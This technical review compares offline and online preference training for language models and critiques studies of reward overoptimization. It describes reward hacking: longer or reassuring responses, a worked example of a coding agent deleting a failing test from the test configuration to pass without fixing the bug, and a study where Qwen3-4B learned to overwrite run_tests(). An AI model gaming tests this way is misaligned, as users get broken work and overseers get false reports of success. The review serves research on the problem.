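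Tang and colleagues reject coverage as the explanation for the gap, while Song and colleagues offer it as one, but the two groups define coverage differently. In Tang's first hypothesis, a dataset has better coverage if its responses are more diverse. In Song's theorems, coverage is the largest ratio between a response's probability under a policy and its probability under the distribution the data came from.

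Suppose a policy writes numbered lists in half its answers. A dataset of answers from twenty other models is diverse, but if 1% of those answers are lists, the ratio of the policy's list frequency to the dataset's is 50. Sampling the dataset from the policy itself lowers this ratio to 1 but makes the dataset less diverse.

The shuffled data score well on both measures for the final policy of the online run. They mix the outputs of 4,000 successive policies, and the final policy contributed 1/4,000 of them, so no response can be more than 4,000 times as likely under that policy as in the mixture. For most responses the ratio will be far smaller. If the policy picked up a habit 100 steps before the end and showed it in 10% of its answers from then on, the habit appears in 0.25% of the data and is 40 times as common under the final policy. The original dataset might not contain the habit at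 all.

The shuffled runs failed even though their data covered one good policy well. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO, which requires the data to cover every policy that training might return. A policy trained on the shuffled record can still drift onto responses that the online run never produced, and no penalty on its own samples corrects this. Tang's experiment is, however, evidence against the hope that collecting more diverse responses would be enough to close the gap.

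The experiment with high-quality data looks like a failure of coverage in Song's sense. A finished online policy rarely writes what the starting policy writes, so its data contain almost no evidence about the responses that the starting policy gives early in training. Tang and colleagues make a similar conjecture in their appendix. They note that theory predicts an improvement on the policy that wrote the data, and suspect that none appeared because that policy covers only a small part of the response space. They also cite Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), who found no clear gain from online training when the reward model's highest-scoring responses already lay within the offline data.

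Song's theorem doesn't show how much of the gap in a real run comes from the bad policies it allows. One way to find out is to add a penalty on DPO's own samples and see how much DPO improves.

### A penalty on samples that nobody scores

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), Song and colleagues' method, does this. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs from the fixed dataset and compute the DPO loss.
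2. Sample new responses from the current policy, without labelling or scoring them.
3. For each sample, compute log(π/π_ref), and lower the sample's probability in proportion to this number.
4. Update the policy on both terms, with a weight λ on the second.

In the three-response example from the theory of coverage, DPO could raise the probability of the unseen response y3 from 10⁻⁸ to 9.5%. HyPO would then sample y3 about once in ten draws and lower its probability with a weight of log(0.095/10⁻⁸), or about 16. The weight for y1, whose probability rose from 50% to 68%, would be only about 0.3.

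Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, using three random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% against human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. At 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a KL divergence of 27, compared with 42.2% and 45 for DPO, though the standard deviation of each win rate was about 2.5 points. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO when they continued training for five passes through the data.

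The gains were smaller in a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered its average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

Ordinary online training applies the KL penalty to each fresh sample and scores the sample with a reward model. HyPO uses fresh samples only for the penalty, so its gain over DPO can't come from any judgement of the new responses. For the same reason, HyPO can't discover exploits by sampling. If the policy happened to write a reassuring closing sentence, no reward model would reward it, and the penalty would make the sentence rarer if it had become more common than under the reference policy. HyPO can still learn whatever the labels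 favour, because it trains on the same pairs as DPO.

However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of staying closer to the reference policy. HyPO ended at a much lower KL divergence, and offline policies often get worse once they have moved too far from the reference. A DPO run with a larger KL weight, or one that stopped earlier, might have recovered some of the 6 points without any sampling. HyPO's win rate also remained below PPO's in a similar setup, so a penalty on unscored samples probably doesn't provide the whole benefit of online training.

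### PPO against DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with DPO directly in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. According to Song and colleagues, PPO did better, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policies each method can return. Every policy that online training can return also minimizes the DPO loss, but DPO can also return policies that online training never would, because they favour responses outside the data.

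Their construction is one of the earlier counterexamples that rely on large reward errors and noiseless labels. Their experiments also isolate the effect of exploration less well than Tang's, because PPO and DPO differ in their loss as well as in where the responses come from. Tang and colleagues note that the earlier study concentrated on improving the implementation of PPO.

### Why learn a reward model first?

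A reward model adds no information about people's preferences beyond what the pairs contain, and neither diversity nor the KL penalty explains why it should help at all. Starting from this puzzle, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that offline and online training have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and optimization is perfect. This holds for any data coverage.

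This seems to contradict Song's theorem because the two papers make different assumptions. Song and colleagues bound the separate reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues give both the same freedom, so a separate reward model can overrate an unseen response as badly as DPO's implicit reward can.

In their experiments the gap appeared anyway. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, and fitted the reward model to the same pairs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from a policy, had the reward model pick the best and the worst, and trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. They call this online DPO, but it is closer to a single round of iterative training with a fixed labelling model, since the policy doesn't write new summaries during the round. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, under review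 for a 2026 conference, gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass through the pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

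The first online run takes as many gradient steps as one pass of DPO. The second takes as many as two passes, counting the DPO run before it. At both matched training lengths, the smaller model gained 6 to 7 points from the reward model, without any new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues accept that weak regularization contributes to the gap but don't think it explains all of it. HyPO's penalty doesn't make DPO perform as well as full online training, and methods without an explicit KL penalty, such as SimPO, do well on several benchmarks. They also point out that both arms of their experiment used the same regularizer. This last argument is weak, because Song's objection is that DPO's regularizer acts only on the training pairs, and those pairs came from the policy itself in only one arm.

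They also ruled out the amount of data as an explanation, because nearly tripling the sampled data by adding prompts barely changed the win rate. When they built a dataset only from the fine-tuned policy's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO from that policy did about as well as offline DPO. This agrees with Tang's finding that offline data work best when they come from the starting policy, and suggests that much of the first round's gain comes from replacing other people's summaries with the policy's own. But a further round from the DPO policy still improved the win rate, so training on samples close to the current policy helps again once the policy has changed.

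The explanation they favour is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a reward model learns more from the same pairs than a policy does. Online training then considers only policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward model. Shi and colleagues' theory points the same way. Two findings support the explanation:

- A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size.
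- The gap nearly disappeared on tasks where judging is about as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was the word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

The tests of the explanation are sensible, but both tasks also differ from ordinary summarization in other ways. For example, a two-word summary leaves little room for drift, so Song's account would also predict a small gap there. A simple reward function can also be wrong. "Longer is better" is very simple, and it accounted for most of what Singhal and colleagues' reward model learned from the WebGPT comparisons. If online training searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, it will avoid much of offline training's haphazard drift but will follow simple errors consistently.

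### How fresh the samples need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) varies how often the copy of the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights. The copy updates every s training steps. Training is online when s = 1 and offline when the copy never updates, because every response then comes from the starting model. All versions of DPO use the same scorer, so this comparison, unlike Tang's, changes only the age of the policy that writes the responses.

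Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on two tasks. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a publicly available reward model scored the responses to requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a GPT-4 judge.

| Training | Update of the sampling model | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
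|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Samples a few steps old were almost as good as new ones, as Tang and colleagues had found with light shuffling. On the chat task, waiting 100 steps between updates made training unstable. One pass through the 1,000 chat prompts takes only 32 steps, so a 1,500-step run repeats each prompt about 47 times. Online training generates new responses on each pass, while offline training reuses the starting model's responses. Some of the 30-point gap on AlpacaEval may therefore come from repetition, which would matter less with more prompts.

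The comparison is at equal training steps, not equal KL divergence, so it can't show whether the online policies improved more per unit of KL or just moved further in a useful direction.

### Does exploration find more exploits?

At equal KL divergence, the online policies in Tang's runs were generally better, so any exploits they had found hurt them less than extrapolation and inherited errors hurt the offline policies. But win rate measures only the net effect, and online training did reach exploits that offline training could not.

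Tang and colleagues describe one such exploit in an appendix. Their proxy reads both responses of a pair together, and such models tend to favour whichever comes first. They randomized the order during the proxy's training, but some bias remained, and they found that online training could easily exploit it. They don't say what the policy learned to write. A constant bonus for first place wouldn't favour any kind of response, since both responses come from the same policy, so the size of the bonus presumably depended on what the first response contained. They removed the bias by having the proxy judge each pair in both orders. An offline policy never queries the proxy, so it couldn't have found this exploit. The published curves therefore show online training after the researchers had found and removed this exploit.

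The online runs at Meta also exposed a weakness in the reward model, which favours long responses. Responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training on the chat task. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't correct the reward, but they chose the checkpoint with the highest length-normalized reward and reported length-controlled win rates. Offline training can also lengthen responses, as it did in Park and colleagues' DPO runs, but an online policy keeps sampling at the greater length and the reward model keeps scoring those samples highly.

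The gold model may also overstate the online policy's performance relative to the offline policy's. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, errors that the gold model shares with the proxy never lower a policy's score. The offline policy may inherit such an error from the labels, but only the online policy searches for responses that exploit it further.

At equal training time, the online policies were again better. In Swamy and colleagues' runs, a second pass of offline DPO gained 2.5 points, while replacing the first pass with one online run gained the smaller model 6.4 points. Measuring training time in steps favors online training, however, because each online step also requires sampling and scoring. Swamy and colleagues generated 25 summaries per post to obtain one pair.

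The risk from exploits also grows with the length of an online run. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current samples fell as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data, so later updates rely on worse judgements. An offline run uses the same labels throughout, but its later updates add KL divergence without improving the answers. Which run has done more damage after a given number of steps depends on the learning rate, the KL weight and when the developer stops, so a ranking at the same number of steps carries over to other settings less reliably than one at equal KL.

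Some of the harm may not show up on the benchmark that developers watch. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Meta model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 47.4% to 35.0%, while roughly doubling its AlpacaEval win rate. Training on both tasks together, with the program checking the mathematics, raised accuracy to 57.3% and kept the gains in chat. Lanchantin and colleagues ran this test only with online DPO, so it doesn't show whether offline training on the same chat prompts would have lowered accuracy as much. It also doesn't show whether the drop came from exploitation of the reward model or from ordinary forgetting.

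## Experiments: several rounds of data collection, and online training after offline

When the policy has moved too far for a fixed reward model to score its responses reliably, developers usually stop training, collect new comparisons between the policy's current responses, fit a new reward model and continue. How well this works depends on how far the policy moves in each round, what developers keep from earlier rounds and who labels the new responses.

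### A formula for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit of rounds. After a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence), the gold score is d · (a − b · log d). Now suppose that developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds and fit a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

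Splitting the run therefore adds b · d · log k to the true reward.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one of the illustrative cases used earlier, a single round has lost its whole gain by a KL divergence of 55 (d = 7.4). If four rounds are used to reach the same point, each covers a distance of 1.85 and gains 1.28, for a total of 5.1. If each round stopped at its own peak, it would gain about 1.36, however many rounds there were.

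The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. For this to hold, each new reward model must be as reliable on the current policy's responses as the first was on the original policy's, and the policy must have as much left to gain in each round. The second condition is doubtful, because a policy that starts better usually has less to gain, as Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy did.

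The formula also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues based on how the KL divergence grew during their runs. This is reasonable if every round moves the policy in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, the KL divergences would add up instead, and four rounds that each covered a distance of 1.85 would end at a distance of about 3.7.

Even under these assumptions, adding rounds doesn't change the term with a, which reflects errors such as random noise in the proxy's scores. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail for large k, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

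### Four rounds with a new reward model each time

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested training in rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
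2. The gold model labels the pairs.
3. A reward model trains on the labels, starting from the same checkpoint in every round.
4. PPO optimizes the policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a KL weight of only 0.0001.

Every setting had eight random seeds except one, which had four. The settings differed in what carried over from one round to the next.

| What carries over | Options |
|---|---|
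| Preference data | The newest batch only; all batches pooled; a sample from all batches, kept at the size of one batch |
| Reward models | The newest only; the average or the lowest score of all models so far; a single model with averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies |

In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, however the data was combined, provided that each round restarted from the fine-tuned model. This held even when the reward model trained only on the newest batch, which was no larger than the first, so the improvement can't come from the amount of data alone. Comparisons between the current policy's responses helped more than the same number between the original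 policy's.

Pooling all the batches worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The sampled mixture, which included old comparisons but was no larger than one batch, did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more comparisons, not from keeping examples of old mistakes. The first reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, about half as many as Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do better than chance. Wolf and colleagues don't compare four rounds with a single round of 4,000 comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the pooled result depends on collecting the data in stages.

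Combining reward models added little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, taking their average or lowest score improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every combination of choices. Average scores understate this remaining overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

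### Policies that could not recover

Restarting from the fine-tuned model in each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the latest checkpoint overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the two models gave steady improvement from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimized most didn't recover.

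The k-round formula describes continuing from the latest policy, but this procedure did poorly, probably because each round went too far. Under the formula, additional rounds multiply losses as well as gains. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round that runs to a KL divergence of 200 loses about 4.6, and four such rounds lose about 18. Wolf and colleagues also observed that the policy's outputs became less varied during prolonged training, which leaves later rounds with less to select from. They recommend early stopping when training doesn't restart from the fine-tuned model.

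Restarting every round from the same place avoids this problem but limits how far the policy can move, since each round has to repeat the movement of earlier ones. It also makes the experiment a less direct test of the formula, because the distances of successive rounds don't accumulate.

Wolf and colleagues also explain why more rounds of data collection and retraining may not converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from a policy optimized against it produces the same model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses, and PPO doesn't satisfy this in general.

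Suppose a policy learns to end every summary with a reassuring sentence. After new labels train the reward model to score that sentence low, the policy switches to padding. The next batch contains padded summaries but no reassuring sentences, so a reward model fitted only to that batch may stop scoring the sentence low, and the policy can return to it. Pooling the data prevents this cycle. The small difference between the sampled mixture and the newest batch suggests that such cycles had little effect over four rounds.

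### Rounds of DPO with a fixed labeller

Developers who can't afford repeated human labelling often have a reward model label every round. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a widely reproducible recipe of this kind for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *RLHF Workflow*. They fitted a reward model once, on a broad collection of public preference data. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote several responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst responses to form a pair. They then ran DPO on all the pairs collected so far, with the original fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

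| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

All three benchmarks use a language model as the judge. On tests with checkable answers, the model trained over several rounds did slightly better than offline DPO on some and slightly worse on others. Dong and colleagues could raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8 and the Arena-Hard score to 35.7, but accuracy on academic tests then dropped significantly. This looks like overoptimization of the benchmarks, and a developer who watched only the judge's scores would have missed it. Dong and colleagues chose which model to report by having people read answers to randomly chosen prompts.

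The clearest exploit in these runs is writing longer responses. On the fine-tuned model's responses, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with length, compared with 0.19 for another public reward model. The trained policy still wrote much longer responses than the fine-tuned model. Dong and colleagues suspect that the reward model's bias caused this, and they tested a version that subtracts a length penalty from the score. New rounds of data collection couldn't have corrected the bias, because the same reward model judged all of them.

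The comparison with offline DPO may also be unequal, because a labeller fitted to a large outside collection of preferences can bring in information that is missing from the smaller dataset used offline. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, removed this advantage by fitting the preference model that labelled the rounds to the same pairs that offline DPO used. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue data labelled by a gold model, then repeated the experiment after swapping the winner and loser in a random subset of the pairs. The table gives win rates according to the gold model, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses.

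| Share of labels swapped | Offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, the third round did much better than offline DPO, although no one had supplied new preferences. Zhang and colleagues credit the separate preference model, which learned the gold model's preferences more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. They tested this by training DPO offline on the preference model's estimated probabilities as well as the original labels. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, about halfway from offline DPO to the third round, without sampling any responses. The rest of the gain presumably came from the policy's own samples.

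At 45% noise, every round made the policy worse, and after the third its true reward was 1.5 below the starting model's. Swapping 45% of the labels turns a 73% preference into a 52% preference, so the preference model was trained mostly on noise. Offline DPO used the same labels and did much less damage. The rounds did more because each one pushed the policy further toward responses that the preference model overrated, and the preference model was never updated on those responses. Because the noise was random, collecting new labels in each round, even equally noisy ones, would have gradually averaged it out.

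### A judge at every step

Online DPO shortens each round of data collection to a single training step. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), in the method of Guo and colleagues (2024) the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a second language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. Having fresh samples throughout training limits extrapolation error, but the preferences come from a model instead of people.

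The gains from training on a language model's feedback depend on how strong the judge is and on the form of its judgements. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning with such feedback came from using a stronger model to judge responses than to write the fine-tuning examples, typically GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 respectively. Fine-tuning on examples written by GPT-4, without reinforcement learning, did better than the existing pipelines. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's numerical scores agree with people more often than its choices between two responses do.

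Self-rewarding models use no outside judge. According to *Self-Judge* (2024), Yuan and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model to score responses, pair the responses by score and train on the pairs with DPO, over several rounds. This can help if the model judges better than it writes, which is also the usual explanation for why a separate reward model helps. But the policy and the judge share every weakness. If the model has learned a false claim, it will write the claim and score it highly, and another round will make it more confident in the claim. Training may improve or worsen the model's judgement, and the developer has no outside labels to check which.

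### Moving the reference policy

Training in rounds also requires choosing a reference model for the KL penalty. Dong and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model as the reference in all three rounds. *BPO* (2024) argues that an online method should instead keep the policy close to the model that generated the current samples, because the evidence is about those samples.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference model during offline training and left the data unchanged. One version blends a fraction α of the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step. The other replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps. They did this because the DPO loss is nearly flat at large leads, so if early training lowered the probability of both responses, little gradient remains to raise the preferred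 one again. Replacing the reference resets the lead to zero and the pair's weight in the gradient to 0.5.

In the toy tree of 27 sequences, both versions with a moving reference reduced the probability of sequences absent from the data, whereas ordinary DPO raised it. These results come from 100 runs. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, moving the reference improved win rates by 8.4% for DPO and 14.3% for IPO. GPT-4 also rated the moving-reference methods higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness when the models compared had the same KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model.

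However, replacing the reference with the trained policy amplifies the preferences in the labels. Suppose people prefer y1 to y2 75% of the time, the reference gives both equal probability, and β = 1. DPO's solution makes y1 three times as likely as y2. If that solution becomes the new reference and training on the same labels reaches the optimum again, y1 becomes nine times as likely, and after another replacement 27 times. When the policy gives one of these two responses, it now gives y1 96% of the time, although people still prefer y1 only 75% of the time. Each full round adds another 1/β to the coefficient of the reward in the optimal policy's exponent, so three rounds are equivalent to dividing β by three.

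The same arithmetic applies to a bias. In the earlier calculation for Reddit summaries, the length gap in the labels raised the average length from about 36 to 64 at β = 0.1, and a second full round would raise it to about 91. The effect is smaller in real runs, which don't reach the optimum before the reference is replaced, but length still increases. A moving reference can reduce extrapolation error while making inherited exploits worse.

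Replacing the reference policy during an online run with a fixed reward model can also make a discovered exploit much more common. If an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward advantage of 8β, the optimal policy under the original reference produces it 0.3% of the time. If that policy then becomes the reference, the new optimal policy produces it 90% of the time.

### Which exploits new labels remove

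In the same example, a batch of 10,000 pairs collected before training would almost certainly contain no copy of the exploit, so nobody could label it. After the first round, when the exploit's share is 0.3%, a batch of that size contains about 60 copies. If raters dislike the exploit, the next reward model will score it low before it becomes common. A batch of 1,000 pairs, as in Wolf and colleagues' rounds, would contain only about six copies. Small batches can therefore miss an exploit until the policy uses it often, which may partly explain why some overoptimization returned in every round.

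If the labels are accurate, new rounds also correct lucky labels on rare responses and extrapolation error, as the theory predicted.

Further rounds of data collection and online training can't remove an exploit that the labeller also likes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labels accurately recorded what the raters thought they saw, so more comparisons from the same raters would have reinforced the behaviour. Better tools for the raters, or a different way of checking the result, could have helped.

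A reward model that labels every round has its own weaknesses and those of the people whose comparisons it learned from. Researchers can correct a weakness by hand only after noticing it, as with the length penalty that Dong and colleagues tried. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) compares several versions of DPO over three rounds with a fixed preference model as the labeller, including an optimistic version and one with a length penalty. The version that combined safeguards against all three problems in the title had the highest length-controlled win rate.

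Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization shrinks, but as is usual in gold-model experiments, the same model labelled the data and scored the policies. With human raters, the gap between the reward model and the raters could shrink in the same way while the policy learned to please the raters rather than help them.

### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Developers often train a model offline first and then online, so the offline stage determines which responses the online stage starts with. If DPO has raised the probability of a response that nobody compared, the online policy will sample it, and the reward model's score will determine whether online training makes it even more common. An offline stage that stays closer to the reference policy should therefore leave fewer such responses for the online stage to exploit.

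Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim the opposite. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at KL weights of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, then trained each policy online on GSM8K mathematics problems against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. Exact-answer accuracy served as the true reward. They measured the damage by the area under the Goodhart gap curve (AUGC), counting only periods when the gap is positive. The gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, after each is divided by its own absolute initial value. The AUGC was 31.1 at the lowest KL weight, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

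Their explanation is that a high KL weight makes the policy's output less varied, so the reward models disagree more about it, and the online run exploits this disagreement. The experiment doesn't support this claim well.

The experiment has only three conditions, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation they report can't be significant at the 5% level they give. They also fit a three-parameter power law to the three points, which they acknowledge gives an exact fit by construction, and use it to recommend a KL weight of about 1.08.

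The online penalty is also proportional to the KL weight β, so before the adjustment for how far each policy has moved, it is 7.7 times as strong in the most cautious condition as in the least cautious one. Any difference between the online runs could come from this penalty rather than from their starting policies.

The measured policies barely differ in the way the explanation requires. Their entropy, a measure of how varied the next token is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three conditions. During online training, the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly, while the least cautious policy's fell. The explanation also includes, at one point, the claim that cautious policies write responses unlike those the reward models trained on, but the measured distance was smaller for the most cautious policy (about 0.163) than for the least cautious one (about 0.175).

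The gap is unstable. In the least cautious run, it swung to about −3 million, which is implausible for quantities that should start near 1. If the first batch had no correct answers, the initial accuracy would be zero, and the formula would divide by a constant of about 10⁻⁷. A later accuracy of 36% would then appear as roughly 3 million, and the swing would reflect better mathematics rather than hacking. Sahoo and colleagues read the mostly negative gap as evidence that the proxy overestimates true performance, but by their definition a negative gap means that the true reward has grown more than the proxy, relative to where each started.

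The theory also predicts the wrong direction. The paper's Proposition 5.1 states that entropy falls or stays the same as the KL weight increases, but the proof in the appendix derives that entropy rises. The proof also leaves the reference policy's probabilities out of the entropy, and when these are included, neither direction holds in general. Suppose the reference policy gives one of two answers 90% of the time and the labels favour the other. A moderately low KL weight then brings the policy closer to an even split, which has the highest entropy. If the labels favour the common answer instead, the same KL weight lowers the entropy.

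Swamy and colleagues' runs also leave the question open because they didn't vary the KL weight β. In those runs, starting the online stage from a DPO policy helped a smaller model and slightly hurt a larger one. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimized policies are hard to recover, which suggests that caution early on is useful, but they studied earlier online rounds, not an offline stage. A proper test would vary β only in the offline stage, keep the online penalty the same, repeat each condition with several seeds, and plot accuracy and proxy reward separately without dividing by their starting values.

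## Experiments: agents trained on recorded episodes and agents trained in a live environment

In most of the experiments so far, a policy wrote a single response and received a single score. An agent takes a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and editing code, and each action changes what it sees next. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the final score. Developers can train an agent on recorded episodes or in a live environment that responds to its actions.

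The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the two settings similarly. Among its examples, WebArena gives agents working websites, while Mind2Web consists of cached snapshots of real websites and records of what people did on them. If an agent working from snapshots chooses a link that nobody clicked, no page will load.

### Four unusual actions in a row

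Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a code repository, and its score depends on whether the tests pass. It can earn full marks without fixing the bug by opening the test runner's configuration, displaying the list of tests, deleting the failing test from the list and submitting. If the agent takes each of these four actions 5% of the time, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.05⁴, or 6.25 in a million.

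| Actions completed | Share of episodes | Expected in 10,000 recordings | Expected in a million live episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 500 | 50,000 |
| First two | 0.25% | 25 | 2,500 |
| First three | 0.0125% | 1.25 | 125 |
| All four | 0.000625% | 0.06 | 6.25 |

The 10,000 recordings have only about a 6% chance of containing the exploit, while a million live episodes almost certainly contain it. About 25 of the recordings show what can happen after the second action, and about one shows what can happen after the third, so an agent trained on them learns almost nothing about the states just before the exploit.

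Rewards for related behaviour can lead an agent to find an exploit sooner in a live run, as with the four-part closing sentence earlier. If looking at the test configuration also helps with honest repairs, and training raises the probability of each of the exploit's first two actions to 50%, the exploit becomes 100 times as likely, rising from 6.25 to 625 in a million.

### What recordings cannot settle

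*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) describes a mathematics model trained with offline reinforcement learning. It argues that a static dataset removes the feedback loops between sampling and training that can make online training unstable, but accepts that offline methods lack exploration. This lack of exploration suggests that an agent trained on recordings can't learn an exploit that no recording contains.

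That is true of what the agent can learn. A second environment could differ from the first only in that its scorer restores the original list of tests before running them, so the exploit gets no reward. There is a 94% chance that none of the 10,000 recordings contains all four actions. In that case, the recordings could equally well have come from either environment, so an offline method would produce the same policy whether or not the exploit is rewarded.

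An agent trained on recorded episodes can still use an exploit that the recordings don't show, because it may generalize from other behaviour. Some recordings may show an agent editing tests for good reasons, and a model that shares parameters across situations may then edit tests without a good reason. In Azarbal's experiment, described earlier, GPT-4o-mini hacked more often after fine-tuning on honest solutions alone.

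Offline reinforcement learning can also join parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose some recordings come from tasks where the agent had to repair the test configuration. Like the exploit, these episodes pass through the state where the list of tests is displayed, and many end with the agent deleting an outdated test and earning full marks. A method that estimates a value for every state will value this one highly and favour the opening moves of the 25 bug-fixing episodes that reached it. The trained agent opens the configuration, deletes a test and submits, although no recording of a bug-fixing task contains this sequence. The recordings don't show whether the scorer would accept it. DPO compares whole episodes without estimating the value of the states in between, so it could join episodes only through shared parameters.

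Recordings from a stronger agent may contain the whole exploit. If the stronger agent takes each of the exploit's four actions 30% of the time, 10,000 recordings will contain about 81 copies of the exploit, along with their scores. An agent trained on these recordings learns the exploit and has evidence that it scores well.

### A loophole that a small model found without help

Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built an environment in which a policy could find an exploit during live training. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, wrote solutions to medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The researchers told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate each solution, but not that defining a function with the same name would replace the real one. They counted a response as a hack if its code failed the real tests but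 passed the model's own.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. GRPO training then used 16 responses per problem and 256 per step. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked about 79% of the time on the evaluation problems, even though the function had other names there. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem and replaced the function anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked almost 0% of the time, so the reward for hacking caused the difference.

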